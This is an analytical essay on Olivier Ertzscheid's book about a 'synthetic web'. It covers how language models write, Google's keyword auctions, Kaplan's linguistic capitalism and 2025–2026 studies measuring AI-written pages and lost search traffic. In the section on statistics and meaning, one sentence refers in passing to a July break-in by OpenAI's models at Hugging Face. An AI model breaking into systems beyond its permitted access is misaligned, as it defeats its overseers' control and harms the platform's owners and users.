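# Olivier Ertzscheid's "Les IA à l'assaut du cyberespace" and the thesis of a synthetic web

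## The book, its author and the web it describes

*Les IA à l'assaut du cyberespace*, by the French information scientist Olivier Ertzscheid, considers what becomes of language and the web once machines can write. The title means roughly "AIs storm cyberspace". The subtitle, *Vers un web synthétique* ("towards a synthetic web"), refers to the book's central idea, a web in which machine-generated documents increasingly appear alongside or replace those that people make. C&F éditions, a publisher in Caen that specialises in digital culture, released the paperback of about 140 pages on 5 June 2024 in its Interventions collection. Hervé Le Crosnier, a former librarian and computer scientist who taught at the University of Caen, founded the publisher.

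### Ertzscheid before 2024

Ertzscheid, born in 1972, is a lecturer in information and communication sciences at the University of Nantes. In France that discipline owes as much to librarianship as to media studies, and Ertzscheid tends to ask a librarian's questions about the internet: who made this document, and who decides whether anyone finds it? His most viewed article on the journals portal Cairn.info is "Human Beings as Documents" (2009), according to his profile page there, *Olivier Ertzscheid*. The Académie de Guyane's *Répertoire de synthèse sur les grands auteurs de l'info-com* (2016), by school librarians in French Guiana, lists him among the field's contemporary thinkers, next to the American social media researcher danah boyd.

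Much of his thinking appears first on his blog, affordance.info. An affordance is what an object or a screen invites its user to do, as a handle invites pulling. *Affordance.info*, a short guide from the Amsterdam research institute Waag, counts more than 3,000 posts on the blog, which covers much more than AI. Ertzscheid regularly criticizes Parcoursup, the French state's platform for allocating university places. He returned to it on 25 November 2026 in *Pourquoi le 10 améliorable est la seule solution raisonnable et légitime*, which discusses that autumn's student protests.

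Ertzscheid pursued the same interests in his earlier books. In the most unusual, *Les classiques connectés* (2016), he rewrote literary classics with a digital vocabulary, keeping the original metre and rhyme where he could. The others are about platforms and their users. He published an introduction to digital identity in 2013, and then *L'appétit des géants* (2017), "the appetite of the giants", which runs to 382 pages and has a preface by the sociologist Antonio Casilli. In it he complains that people moved all their online activity onto a few platforms and so created companies whose algorithms sort, and eventually decide, what they see. *Le monde selon Zuckerberg* (2020), "the world according to Zuckerberg", is only 112 pages long and appeared in the same collection as the 2024 book.

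Two ideas in that 2020 essay lead directly to the later one. Gilles Rouet (2021), in a review of *Le monde selon Zuckerberg*, picks out the remark that Google had become more an answer engine than a search engine, because it anticipates what its users will ask. He also quotes a line about Google auctioning search words to advertisers, "Quand les mots ont un prix, ils cessent d'avoir un sens" (when words have a price, they stop having a meaning). So Ertzscheid had an account of the economics of language before ChatGPT existed, though it did not yet include a machine that could produce words as well as sell them. Rouet liked the book, but he found its concepts thinly developed in places and the phrase "attentional mafia" excessive. He also noticed that many of its themes had started on the blog. The book collects nineteen short texts that can stand alone, and readers can expect concise essays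 from Ertzscheid more than a worked-out theory.

### How readers reached pages, and how pages paid

The web that Ertzscheid sees under threat is built on links. Tim Berners-Lee, who invented the web around 1990, did not patent it, and anyone could write a page and link it to any other. In the 2020 book, Ertzscheid laments that "we are losing" everything Berners-Lee invented, because people now publish inside platforms, in whatever form those platforms impose.

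Search engines grew on top of those links. A program called a crawler follows links from page to page and copies what it finds. From the copies the engine builds an index, a list that pairs every word with the pages containing it. When someone types a query, the engine pulls out the matching pages and sorts them, and the sorting is the hard part. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, solved it by treating a link as a vote. In their original scheme a page shares out its own score among the pages it links to, so a page with a score of 6 and three outgoing links passes 2 points to each, and the calculation repeats until the scores settle. Google has since added a great many other signals. But at the outset its ranking was a way of adding up the choices that people had made when they decided what was worth linking to. (People also sold links and built junk pages to game the scores. The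 web had a spam problem long before language models.)

For 25 years, being visible online meant ranking well on Google, according to Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *L'IA est-elle le nouveau concurrent des moteurs de recherche ?* (2026). Jürg Tschirren puts Google's share of the search market at 90% in *Internet du zéro clic*, a set of slides from the Swiss broadcaster SRF. Site owners accepted this dependence and let Google copy their pages for free because it sent them readers, whom they could show advertisements or persuade to subscribe.

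To illustrate the bargain with invented figures, suppose a household-tips site gets 200,000 visits a month from Google and advertisers pay it €5 per thousand visits, or €1,000 a month. If half of those readers now find what they need without leaving Google's page, the site earns €500, while its articles cost as much to write as before. Many pages never earned any money, but their authors wanted readers, corrections or new contributors, and these also depend on visits from Google.

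### How a language model writes

A large language model is a program, trained on large amounts of text, that writes by repeatedly predicting a likely next piece of text. Stéphane Bortzmeyer, a French network engineer, distinguishes three parts of such a system: a corpus of texts, such as the web archive Common Crawl; the costly computation that condenses the corpus into a model; and the model itself, which then runs at a user's request. He adds that many developers say very little about what went into their corpus.

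During training, the program sees a stretch of text with the continuation hidden, guesses what comes next, and compares the guess with what the human author wrote. Each error shifts the model's internal numbers slightly, so that the right word would have been a bit more likely. After an enormous number of rounds the model can take almost any opening and assign a probability to every possible next word (strictly, every next fragment of a word). Take the opening "She opened the letter and began to", and pretend that only three words could follow:

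| Candidate next word | Probability |
|---|---|
| read | 0.70 |
| cry | 0.25 |
| sing | 0.05 |

The program now draws one of the three words at random, in proportion to these numbers. In a hundred runs it would write "read" about seventy times and "sing" about five. It adds the chosen word to the sentence and repeats the process with the longer text until it has produced a whole article.

Developers can also adjust the probabilities with a setting called temperature. At a temperature of 0.5, the program squares each probability and rescales the results so that they add up to one. "Read" rises to about 0.88, "cry" drops to 0.11, and "sing" falls from 1 in 20 to about 1 in 220. Because a low temperature favors likely words, it produces safe, even prose, which is one reason text from the same model can sound so alike.

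Alexandre Gefen, in *Machines à écrire*, describes GPT-3, a forerunner of the model behind ChatGPT, as a machine trained to predict statistically probable text. The publisher's summary of Ertzscheid's book puts it more sharply, saying that these programs replace meaning with statistics. That is right about the first stage of training, but it is a much less reliable account of what a trained model can do, because the use of statistics doesn't rule out that something else has formed inside the model. A program best predicts the last figure in a worked sum by getting the arithmetic right, and developers now follow the prediction stage with further training that rewards correct or useful answers.

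Image generators such as Dall-E, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion, which surprised the art world in 2022, mostly start from random noise and remove it in many small steps. The user's description guides every step, and the whole picture sharpens at once instead of growing piece by piece.

### Between ChatGPT and the AI answer

Ertzscheid's book came out eighteen months after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Google had only just begun to combine search with generative AI in its AI Overviews (*Aperçus IA* in French), which are AI-written summaries that appear above the links in its search results. Tschirren dates their introduction to May 2024 in the United States, weeks before the book, and to March 2025 in Switzerland. His example is a red wine stain on a carpet. Google used to offer a list of sites with advice. It now shows a paragraph telling the reader to dab the stain with a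 clean cloth and, if it persists, to try sparkling water or diluted vinegar and detergent, so the reader has no particular need to visit a site.

Google launched its summaries late in France, on 22 July 2026. Lisa Imperatrice (2026) had reported in *Adieu les sites web* on 30 June that they would arrive that summer, and Ertzscheid published a blog post about them on the day of the launch. So for most of the book's first French readers, ChatGPT and Google were separate websites, and Google still returned a page of links. Whatever Ertzscheid wrote in 2024 about machines standing between readers and the web was largely a forecast for them.

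Arcep (2026), the French telecoms regulator, has since described the change in similar terms. It wrote in January that people no longer need to browse from link to link because an AI service selects and rewords the information and offers a single answer, which limits their direct access to the sources. By September, according to Loris Guémart (2026) in *"Aperçu IA" de Google*, the owners of the French press had taken legal action over the readers they expected to lose. In *Google répond à vos questions avec l'IA*, Benjamin Hue (2026) urged visitors to the radio station RTL's site not to stop clicking on links.

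Another worry, besides lost visits to websites, is that AI summaries leave readers with less choice. Tristan Mendès France (2026), in *On fait tous confiance aux aperçus IA de Google*, tested the summaries on health questions. When he looked for a book on Lyme disease, all 24 summaries he collected recommended the same one, with no warning. The book's author defends an account of chronic Lyme disease that 24 learned societies reject. Mendès France was looking for failures of this kind, so the result doesn't show how common they are. It does show that readers lose alternatives when one recommendation replaces ten links. A list might well have had the same book at the top, but with other titles below it.

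### Earlier versions of the fear

The American literary scholar Matthew Kirschenbaum imagined a web full of machine prose before Ertzscheid did. His essay "Prepare for the Textpocalypse" appeared in *The Atlantic* on 8 March 2023, little more than three months after ChatGPT's release. According to Davin Heckman's summary in the journal *electronic book review*, generative AI first takes over the great middle range of everyday writing, starting with the word processor. Later models then train on text that earlier models produced. The volume keeps growing, and human writing, which is slow and laborious, matters less and less. On this account, the danger comes from the quantity of text and would be much the same whoever owned the machines, whereas Ertzscheid's main concern is who owns them.

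Heckman's own extension of the essay comes closer. He treats language as a commodity and worries about its use as "an industrial tool for social engineering", wording that closely resembles the French book's back cover. But he expects the boom in words to end in a bust, because the places where people talk lose their value once hollow text fills them. Ertzscheid's publisher ends its summary by asking whether a new "linguistic class struggle" is beginning between those who control the industrial production of language and those who depend on it. The two views are hard to reconcile. If words become worthless, it is unclear what power their producers hold, unless it comes from something else, such as owning the page where everybody asks their questions.

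Heckman also defends this kind of writing in general, arguing that critics of technology should be free to consider what could go wrong without first proving that it already has. That was reasonable in the months after ChatGPT's release, but it is a weaker defence now that researchers have had several years to count machine-written pages and lost visits.

According to the summary, people improperly call these programs "artificial intelligence", an objection other French critics share. In *L'intelligence artificielle peut-elle être collective ?*, Anne Alombert (2025) groups the phrase with "smart" phones and "machine learning" as habits of speech that implicitly credit devices with mental abilities. She also asks whether people could produce AI collectively and so escape the control of private companies. Ertzscheid also connects his objection to the term with a complaint about ownership.

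According to the publisher's summary, Ertzscheid holds that language has become an industrial product in the age of ChatGPT, and that a linguistic capitalism, in which companies make money from words, is emerging with it. He argues that programs wrongly called intelligent replace meaning with statistics and mass-produce documents, building up a synthetic web. In his view, technology leaders from Zuckerberg to Musk now want robots to tell people what to do, what to say and where to look, and no longer aim to let people talk to one another or even to robots.

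## The argument: industrial language, a machine-written web and the companies behind it

The argument starts with how the programs work and ends with who has power over language. It has five steps, and four of them come directly from the publisher's summary of Ertzscheid's book:

1. "Artificial intelligence" is the wrong name for artefacts that replace meaning with statistics.
2. These artefacts turn the production of documents into an industry.
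3. Machine-made text and images therefore flood the web and displace human work. The summary names the result, a synthetic web. Ertzscheid describes the flood itself in a passage of the book that Thomas Tari (2025), in *sociologie du lien hypertexte*, a set of lecture slides, quotes at some length. The displacement is an inference from the two.
4. Technology leaders "from Zuckerberg to Musk" want robots to tell people what to do, what to say and where to look.
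5. A linguistic class struggle may be starting.

The steps depend on one another less than their order suggests. A machine can fill the web with documents whether or not it understands them, and a company can profit from the result without having planned it. A reader can therefore reject the first step, or the fourth, and still accept the rest.

### Statistics and meaning

The best-known argument for the first step is a thought experiment that the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller published in 2020. Two people stranded on separate islands send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable and learns which replies tend to follow which messages, though it has never seen anything the messages are about. It then cuts the cable and answers in place of one of the islanders. It can handle small talk, but when the other islander writes that a bear is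 attacking and asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, it can't give useful advice because it doesn't know what a bear or a stick is. Bender and Koller conclude that meaning is a relation between words and something outside language, and that nobody can learn this relation from the words alone.

Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues gave the criticism its popular name, "stochastic parrots", a year later. *Does Writing have a Future?* summarizes it as the claim that language models produce sequences of words that seem logical but cannot understand any of them. The essay rejects this criticism as "logocentrism", roughly the habit of treating written words as second-rate unless they express a speaker's thought.

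A more detailed reply comes from Ertzscheid's own discipline. Amar Lakel (2025), in *Ne dites plus LLM*, proposes to rename large language models "large discourse models", because they learn more than which words go together. They also pick up genres, tones, norms and the positions from which people speak. A letter of condolence, for example, follows conventions about who may write it, how soon it mentions the dead person and what it leaves out, and a model that continues such letters well has to pick these up. Lakel's explanation is that three things shape every document: regularities in the world, the mind and body of the person who wrote it, and the social setting. A model trained on documents therefore gets at all three indirectly, although it has no direct experience of the world. Lakel goes further and suggests that the rules of grammar and argument may themselves be high-level descriptions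 of statistical regularities. If so, "meaning" and "statistics" are poor opposites to begin with. (This is a theoretical proposal with a program of tests attached, and the tests would have to bear it out.)

The octopus argument also included a prediction that now looks wrong. Today's models answer questions about bears and sticks quite well, because people have written a great deal about both. Mathematics provides stronger evidence. In *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026), OpenAI published its models' proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. The proof also exists in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step against fixed rules, so a step that merely sounds like mathematics fails. The models could not have copied the proof, because nobody had proved the conjecture before.

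This refutes the strong reading of the first step, that statistical training can only produce plausible imitations of what people have already written. It also makes "wrongly called intelligent" hard to defend if intelligence means the ability to solve difficult problems. A defender of the book could fairly reply that Lean checks only form, so mathematics is the subject where a machine with no contact with the world should do best. The proof doesn't settle whether a model knows what a wave is in the way a swimmer does, but denying that it does is a much smaller claim than the one in the publisher's summary.

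A better model makes machine-written advice more likely to be right, but there may still be nobody who can vouch for it, and that may be closer to what a librarian cares about. A person who claims that diluted vinegar removes wine stains can be asked how they know. When a program writes the same sentence, there may be nobody who has tried the vinegar or who will answer for the advice.

Ertzscheid's position here has shifted slightly. In *La fable et le mythe. L’IA et la fin des collectifs* (2026), he still insists that the name "AI" is above all a story, but in *L’Intelligence artificielle comme nécrotechnie* (2026), he no longer accepts that the July break-in by OpenAI's models at the AI platform Hugging Face was just a story for investors.

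### How Google sells words

The term "linguistic capitalism" is older than generative AI. Frédéric Kaplan, a researcher at the Swiss technical university EPFL, introduced it in *Le Monde diplomatique* in November 2011 to describe Google's business. His *Linguistic Capitalism and Algorithmic Mediation* explained three years later how that business works. He argued that Google had earned its $50 billion in revenue in 2012 by selling words.

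Whenever someone searches, Google holds an auction for the advertising space next to the results. Advertisers have already chosen keywords, such as "vacation", and the most they would pay for a click. Google gives each ad a quality score from 1 to 10, based on how relevant the ad is, how often people click on it and how good the linked site is. It then multiplies the bid by the score, and the ad with the highest product wins. The winner pays a bit less than its maximum, because the runner-up determines the price.

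Suppose advertiser A bids €1 a click and has a quality score of 8, while advertiser B bids €2 with a score of 3.

| Advertiser | Highest bid per click | Quality score | Bid × score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | €1 | 8 | 8 |
| B | €2 | 3 | 6 |

A wins by 8 to 6 despite bidding half as much as B. A then pays the lowest price at which it would still have matched B. That price times 8 must equal 6, so A pays 6/8, or €0.75 a click.

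Google has good reason to let the lower bidder win, since it earns nothing from an ad nobody clicks on. If a thousand people see the page, A's ad might get 80 clicks and B's 30. A would then pay 80 × €0.75, or €60. If Google had ignored quality and sold the space to the highest bidder at the runner-up's price, B would have paid 30 × €1, or €30.

The wording of an ad therefore has monetary value. If B rewrites its ad and raises its score from 3 to 5, its bid times its score rises to 10. B now beats A without raising its bid, and pays 8/5, or €1.60, per click.

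According to Kaplan, Google ran such auctions about three billion times a day in 2012, and prices followed the world: "snowboarding" and "bikini" rose and fell with the seasons, and "gold" with fears of a financial crisis. Anna Jobin (2023), who had studied the effects of Google's autocompletion with Kaplan, puts Alphabet's revenue from web search at about $160 billion in 2022. (Alphabet is Google's parent company.)

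Kaplan's more original claim is that this market changes how people write. When Google corrects a typo in the search box, it helps the user, but it also replaces a word few advertisers bid on with one it can sell. When it completes a half-typed sentence, it nudges the user towards a more common phrase, which advertisers are more likely to have bid on. Kaplan concludes that Google runs an "economy of expression" more than an economy of attention, because it gains most when people write through its tools. He writes that autocompletion may have no explicit bias towards expensive words, but that it would still make language more regular and so easier to sell.

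### When the seller also writes

In the business Kaplan described in 2014, people outside Google still wrote nearly all the text. Advertisers wrote the ads, site owners wrote the pages, and users wrote the queries. Google sorted this text and charged advertisers for space beside it.

A company with a language model can take over the writing as well. Google already offers to generate headlines and descriptions for advertisers. In the example above, one company could improve B's ad, award it the higher score and collect the higher price. If the better ad drew 50 clicks per thousand views, B would pay 50 × €1.60, or €80, compared with the €60 Google was getting from A. The company can also answer a query itself, as Google does in its AI Overviews, or sell language directly. AI companies charge business customers a list price per token, or word fragment.

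Kaplan has updated his account in a short book, *Dealers de mots*. In *Dans le capitalisme des mots*, a review of that book, the French technology writer Hubert Guillaud (2026) explains that the new profit comes from separating the value of texts from the work of writing them. Companies collect existing texts, ideally without paying, and make new value out of them. On this view, language models continue what Google was already doing when it ranked pages and auctioned keywords. OpenAI, which had no comparable store of text, built one by harvesting the web. Kaplan measures a company's linguistic capital by the total length of the token sequences to which it has exclusive access. By this definition, people's conversations with a chatbot count as capital because only the chatbot's owner can read all of them, while a public web page gives no company an advantage because every company can copy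 it.

Prices also show why cheap writing should lead to a flood of pages, the third step of Ertzscheid's argument. If the household-tips site that earns €5 per thousand visits pays a freelance writer €100 for an article, the article needs 20,000 visits to cover its cost. If using a model costs €10 per million tokens, a thousand-word article of about 1,300 tokens costs €0.013 and pays for itself after three visits. At that price, it makes sense to publish pages on every stain and every fabric, even if almost nobody will read them.

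The claim that machine-written pages displace human writers also assumes that those pages get some of the readers. Suppose articles about stain removal get 100,000 visits in total, enough to pay for five freelance articles. If machine-written pages take half of those visits, the remaining 50,000 can pay for only two. But if the search engine buries the machine-written pages, the freelancers lose nothing, no matter how many of those pages there are. A count of pages, like the figure in the headline of Les Echos' *Plus d'un tiers du Web est écrit par des IA*, can therefore show that the web has a great many machine-written pages, but not how they have affected human writers.

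In the passage that Tari quotes, Ertzscheid calls the web synthetic because little that is "natural" remains in its interactions or in the information that circulates there. He describes a loop in which bots and algorithms produce or arrange content, this content helps to produce more content and more bots, and all of it goes into the huge datasets on which companies train their next models. He calls this both an inflation and an inertia. The word "inertia" suggests a web that grows without anything new coming into it.

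Tari pairs the passage with a figure from the security company Imperva, which found that automated traffic had reached 51% of all web traffic. That fits Ertzscheid's remark about interactions, but it doesn't measure how many pages machines wrote, because a crawler that copies a thousand human-written articles adds a thousand automated visits without adding any text.

Kaplan had already described this loop in 2014. He separated "primary" texts, which people had written alone, from "secondary" texts that algorithms had helped to shape, such as machine translations, automatic summaries, spam and even Wikipedia articles that bots had tidied up. He expected statistical models to learn from these texts and suggest their odd phrasings to human writers, until those phrasings became part of natural languages. In 2024 Ertzscheid mostly adds that this is happening on a larger scale, and he suspects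 that someone wants it to happen.

### From Zuckerberg to Musk

The summary claims that company leaders want robots to direct people and no longer want to help people talk to one another. Since the book appeared, the two leaders it names have both launched products that test this claim.

In September 2025, Meta introduced Vibes, a feed of short AI-generated videos in its Meta AI app. Users can change a clip by describing what they want, then post the result there or on Instagram and Facebook. Meta said the feed was meant to help people find creative inspiration and try its video tools, and that it would become more personal over time. The company brought Vibes to Europe that November and was testing it as a separate app in early 2026.

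On its face, Vibes fits Ertzscheid's "where to look" and little else. Software picks the next video, as it does on Instagram, and other software generates it. But a person still thought of the clip and may send it to a friend, so Vibes is also a way for people to communicate. Zuckerberg has been franker with investors than Meta was with users, saying on an earnings call in October 2024 that he expected AI-generated and AI-summarized material to become a whole new category of content in the company's feeds. In an interview with the newsletter *Stratechery* in May 2025, he described a future in which a business gives Meta a goal and access to a bank account, and Meta takes care of the ad. These stated aims support the idea of industrial language better than anything in the launch of Vibes. It is simpler to infer that Meta wants an endless supply of things to show next to advertisements than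 that it wants to replace the people who post on its services or to tell users what to think.

The second half of the claim is weaker. Meta still runs WhatsApp, which more than three billion people use mainly to talk to one another, and the company has shown no sign of wanting to change that.

Musk's case is stronger evidence for the book. In October 2025 his company xAI launched Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by its Grok model. It opened with about 885,000 articles, some of them adapted from Wikipedia with only small changes. Readers can propose corrections but can't edit articles, and Grok accepts or rejects the proposals. Volunteers, by contrast, write and argue over Wikipedia's pages, which number more than 200 million across all languages according to CNRS Le journal's *Wikipédia face à la menace des IA*. Jérôme Hergueux, the expert in that article, counts AI among the threats to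 the project. By early 2026 Grokipedia had grown to several million articles, and *The Guardian* had found ChatGPT citing it as a source. ChatGPT was then passing on what another company's model had written, which is the loop Ertzscheid describes.

Musk said that Grokipedia's goal was the truth and that it would improve on Wikipedia, which he considers politically biased. In June 2025 he had announced a broader plan, in which xAI would use Grok to "rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge, adding missing information and deleting errors", and then retrain Grok on the result. The company would thus use its own model to determine what counts as an error, and train later models on those corrections. A reader who disagrees with a Grokipedia article has to get Grok to accept the change, whereas a Wikipedia reader can edit the text and defend the edit to other people.

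The evidence for a common "project" is weak. The idea fits one of the two men fairly well and the other only in part, and companies that mainly sell subscriptions or tokens have no obvious stake in directing their customers' attention. But Ertzscheid's argument doesn't depend on a common project. A feed steers attention and an AI-written encyclopedia shapes beliefs whatever the owner intended, and control over language would raise the same political questions even if no one had planned it.

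### Who the classes would be

Kaplan explains how companies make money from words but says less about who might resist them. In *La liste*, Guillaud (2026) finds that Kaplan's account often seems depoliticized. To bring political power back in, he pairs it with a book by Cécile Alduy, a professor of literature at Stanford, on the lists of words that the Trump administration has banned. Ertzscheid also brings in political power with his "linguistic class struggle", which takes Marx's division between those who own the means of production and those who must work for them and applies it to the production of language.

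Part of the comparison with Marx fits well. Guillaud, writing about Kaplan, says that people now rent their powers of expression from others, and the companies that rent them out built their machines from what those people had written. A freelance writer whose old articles helped train the model that now undercuts her closely resembles Marx's worker.

Other people are harder to place on one side. Someone who has to write to a government office in a foreign language benefits a good deal from a chatbot but also depends on it. Newspaper publishers complain that AI companies take their readers, yet they also own archives that those companies will pay for. *Le Monde* signed such an agreement with OpenAI in March 2024, three months before Ertzscheid's book came out. By Kaplan's definition, a publisher with a closed archive holds linguistic capital, and the journalists who wrote that archive may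 be on the opposite side from their employer. Ownership of the machines is also less exclusive than it sounds, since several developers let anyone download their models and run them without paying per word. Computing power to train the largest models is still scarce, and so is the position of intermediary between readers and the web. Google held much of that position long before its software could generate text.

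## What measurements and experiments show about a synthetic web

A flood of machine-written pages could mean that machines write much of what goes online this year, much of everything already online, or much of what people actually read. These shares can be very far apart. Imagine a web of 1,000 pages, all written by people. Over a year people add 100 pages and machines add another 100. Machines have then written half of the new pages, but only 100 of the 1,200 pages that now exist, or about 8%. If each human-written page gets 90 visits and each machine-written page gets 10, the machine-written pages receive 1,000 visits out of 100,000, or 1%. (All of these numbers are invented.)

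In *IA générative* (2026), the French regulator Arcep cites the music streaming service Deezer, which said in September 2025 that 28% of the new tracks it received each day were entirely AI-generated. Deezer said such tracks made up only about 0.5% of what its users played.

### Counting the pages

The highest of the recent figures comes from *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, a study by the search-marketing agency Graphite. Graphite sampled 55,400 English articles published from January 2020 to March 2026 from the web archive Common Crawl, ran each one through three commercial detectors (Pangram, Copyleaks and GPTZero), and averaged the results. The share written mainly by machines reached 36% within a year of ChatGPT's release. It has stayed near half since early 2025, and was 49.9% in the first quarter of 2026. Graphite only counted pages with a publication date and a hidden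 tag that identifies them as articles. Publishers often add such tags for search engines, so the sample probably leans towards sites that want search traffic and have the most to gain from cheap text.

Some people expected AI's share to be far higher than half. According to Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025), a Europol report estimated in 2022 that AI would generate 90% of online content by 2026.

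The share is much lower across pages of all ages. In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) took 10,000 English pages from each of 49 Common Crawl snapshots between January 2021 and July 2026. They used a free detector from Pangram, which also sells detection. In the latest snapshot, it flagged 10% of all pages and 35% of those with a publication date after ChatGPT's release. The Pew Research Center, which ran the study, cautions about the second figure because only 10% to 15% of pages carry a date in their code, and these aren't a random selection. The Les Echos headline that AI writes more than a third of the web is therefore about right for recent pages but much too high for Pew's sample as a whole.

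*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, by Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), is the most thorough count so far. They analyzed 5.1 million pages in all languages from 71 snapshots, the last from August 2026, and corrected for the AI detectors' mistakes. They estimate that 23.6% of pages contained text that AI had written or edited. The share rose by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

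| Study | Pages counted | Latest data | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graphite | New English articles | Early 2026 | About 50% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages of any age | July 2026 | 10% |
| Visokay and colleagues | Pages of any age and language with enough text | August 2026 | 23.6% |

Graphite's plateau is compatible with this continuing rise. If the invented web had a second year identical to its first, machines would still write half of the new pages, but their share of all pages would rise from 8% to 14%. It is harder to explain in this way why the rise is speeding up. The acceleration may come from shop pages, company sites and lightly edited text, which Graphite mostly left out. The line between human and AI writing is blurry in any case, since many articles now mix the two, as Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) points out.

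In France, Arcep repeats a still higher estimate, from Amazon Web Services, that AI had probably generated or translated 57% of the text online. The figure goes back to research on machine translation, so it includes text that people wrote and software translated. For example, a recipe that a person wrote in Italian and a program translated into six other languages adds to the 57%.

### What detectors get wrong

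A detector misses some machine-written pages and wrongly flags some human ones, so the share it flags has two parts:

flagged share = true share × detection rate + (1 − true share) × false-positive rate

Solving for the true share gives

true share = (flagged share − false-positive rate) / (detection rate − false-positive rate)

Suppose a detector catches 90% of machine-written text and wrongly flags 5% of human text. If it flags 40% of pages, the true share of machine-written pages is (0.40 − 0.05)/(0.90 − 0.05), or about 41%. The two errors almost cancel out in this example, but they often don't. If the same detector flagged 10% of pages, the true share would be only about 6%. If another detector caught 36% of machine-written text and wrongly flagged 1% of human text, flagging 10% of pages would imply a true share of about 26%.

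The 36% in the last example is the actual rate at which Pangram's free model, the main detector Visokay and colleagues used, caught machine-written text in languages other than English. Their test texts included German, Russian and Chinese but no French. They estimate that AI wrote or edited 17% of pages with no English on them, compared with 33% of English-only pages, and they warn against applying the 17% to any single language. So there is still no good figure for the French web, which most of Ertzscheid's readers use.

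To measure false positives, the researchers ran their detectors on snapshots from before 2022, when almost every flag had to be a mistake. The main detector flagged 28.5% of the old pages that mixed English with another language, and its mistakes clustered on particular sites, possibly because page templates triggered it. After the researchers corrected for such errors, most changes to their assumptions moved the 23.6% estimate by little more than a percentage point. Assuming that the detectors' error rates had stayed the same since 2021 raised the estimate to 27.7%, but that version fitted the data much worse.

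Visokay and colleagues' figure for English-only pages is 33%, about three times Pew's 10%. Most of the difference probably comes from what each team counted, and detector error doesn't explain it. Visokay's team removed menus and other clutter, and dropped pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text. They calculate that without these steps, the same detector would flag 13% to 19% of English pages, still more than Pew found. Depending on what counts as a page, AI has contributed to between a tenth and a third of the English web.

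The studies are also not fully independent of one another, because all of them used at least one Pangram detector. If Pangram's detectors share a systematic error, it affects all of these results. The company also gave Visokay and colleagues free credits, though they report that it had no say in the research.

### Where machine-written text sits

Machine-written text is most common on sites that few others link to. Visokay and colleagues ranked sites by PageRank, Google's original link-based score. In the top group, a few hundred sites such as Wikimedia and the Internet Archive, AI had written or edited 11.6% of pages. In the bottom group, which includes a Swedish rabbit breeder and a dog-walking service in Louisville, the share was 27.5%. On American government and university sites, it was about 6%.

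A person who followed links at random would spend about 30% of their time on the top group, which holds less than 3% of the pages. By a rough calculation, weighting the groups this way lowers the overall share from 23.6% to between 16% and 21%. Real readers don't click at random, and they spend much of their time in apps and on social networks that Common Crawl barely covers. Nobody has yet measured how much of what people read online comes from machines.

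Graphite reports from a separate study that AI-generated articles mostly don't appear in Google's results or ChatGPT's answers, and suspects that publishers stopped increasing their output for this reason. Graphite has a commercial interest in this finding because it sells help with appearing in both. If the finding is right, most AI-generated articles are on parts of the web that few people visit.

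Ertzscheid also complains of "inertia", or growth without novelty. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) tested several versions of this worry on English pages that the Internet Archive had first saved between August 2022 and May 2025. By May 2025, AI had written or helped to write about 35% of newly published sites. These sites were 33% more similar to one another in meaning than other new sites were, and far more cheerful. In months when AI's share was higher, the whole sample was also more alike in meaning.

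Although 83% of the Americans surveyed believed that writing styles were converging, the researchers found no significant sign of this or of false statements becoming more common. With 33 monthly samples, however, they could easily have missed a modest effect. The link they did find gives modest support to Ertzscheid's complaint, but it is open to doubt. Anything else that changed steadily over those years would produce the same pattern, and machine-written sites may simply cover a narrower range of commercial subjects.

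### Visits after the AI answer

AI Overviews are more likely to cause lost visits than obscure machine-written pages are, because the Overviews reach people who were about to choose a site. Most of the evidence comes from countries that had the feature before France did.

*Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) tracked what a panel of Google users did after each search. About 18% of searches produced an AI Overview summary. People clicked a source inside the summary on 1% of visits to these pages. They clicked a search result on 8% of visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without a summary.

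The researchers explicitly do not claim that the summaries caused the halving of clicks. Google decides when to show a summary. If it does so mainly for questions with short answers, such as the boiling point of ethanol, many of those users would not have clicked on anything even without a summary.

A before-and-after comparison of total traffic can't show how much of a change is due to AI. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported in October 2025 that human page views had fallen by roughly 8% in a year, and it attributed the decline to both AI answers and young people's preference for social video.

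*Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (2026) uses a better design, which economists call difference-in-differences. Researchers took about 500,000 Wikipedia articles that exist in both English and German, and a similar number in English and French. They compared search visits before and after May 2024, when the summaries reached English-speaking users first. Suppose, with invented numbers, that visits to the English articles fell by 20% and visits to the same articles in German fell by 8%. The researchers would treat the German decline as what would have happened without the summaries, and attribute the remaining drop of about 12 percentage points to the summaries.

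The correction is needed because search visits also fell in the German and French editions. The English figures alone would overstate the effect of Google's summaries. The method still assumes that the editions would otherwise have followed parallel trends. If English speakers also switched to ChatGPT sooner than Germans did, part of the 12 points would be due to ChatGPT.

Other studies rely on differences in timing. *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (2026) compares the search habits of people who took up ChatGPT earlier and later. *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (2025) compares news publishers that blocked AI companies' crawlers at different times. Publishers lost traffic after blocking the crawlers, so AI services may also bring readers to news sites, or at least keep readers aware of a newspaper. The most convincing test would be to hide the AI summaries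 from randomly chosen users, which Google could do easily.

The French launch in July 2026 offers another good opportunity to measure the effect of Google's summaries. According to Guémart, the drop in media audiences abroad alarmed French publishers. Four months is a short time to measure any loss of their own, but a French newspaper also has readers in Switzerland, who already had the summaries. Only its readers in France saw Google change that July. If visits from Google fell much more sharply among readers in France than among those in Switzerland, the summaries would be the obvious explanation.

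### From lost visits to lost writing

A fall in visits doesn't necessarily mean that people are writing less, and AI's share of pages doesn't measure whether they are. In the invented web above, people wrote 100 pages a year both before and after machines began producing pages, but their share of new pages fell from all to half.

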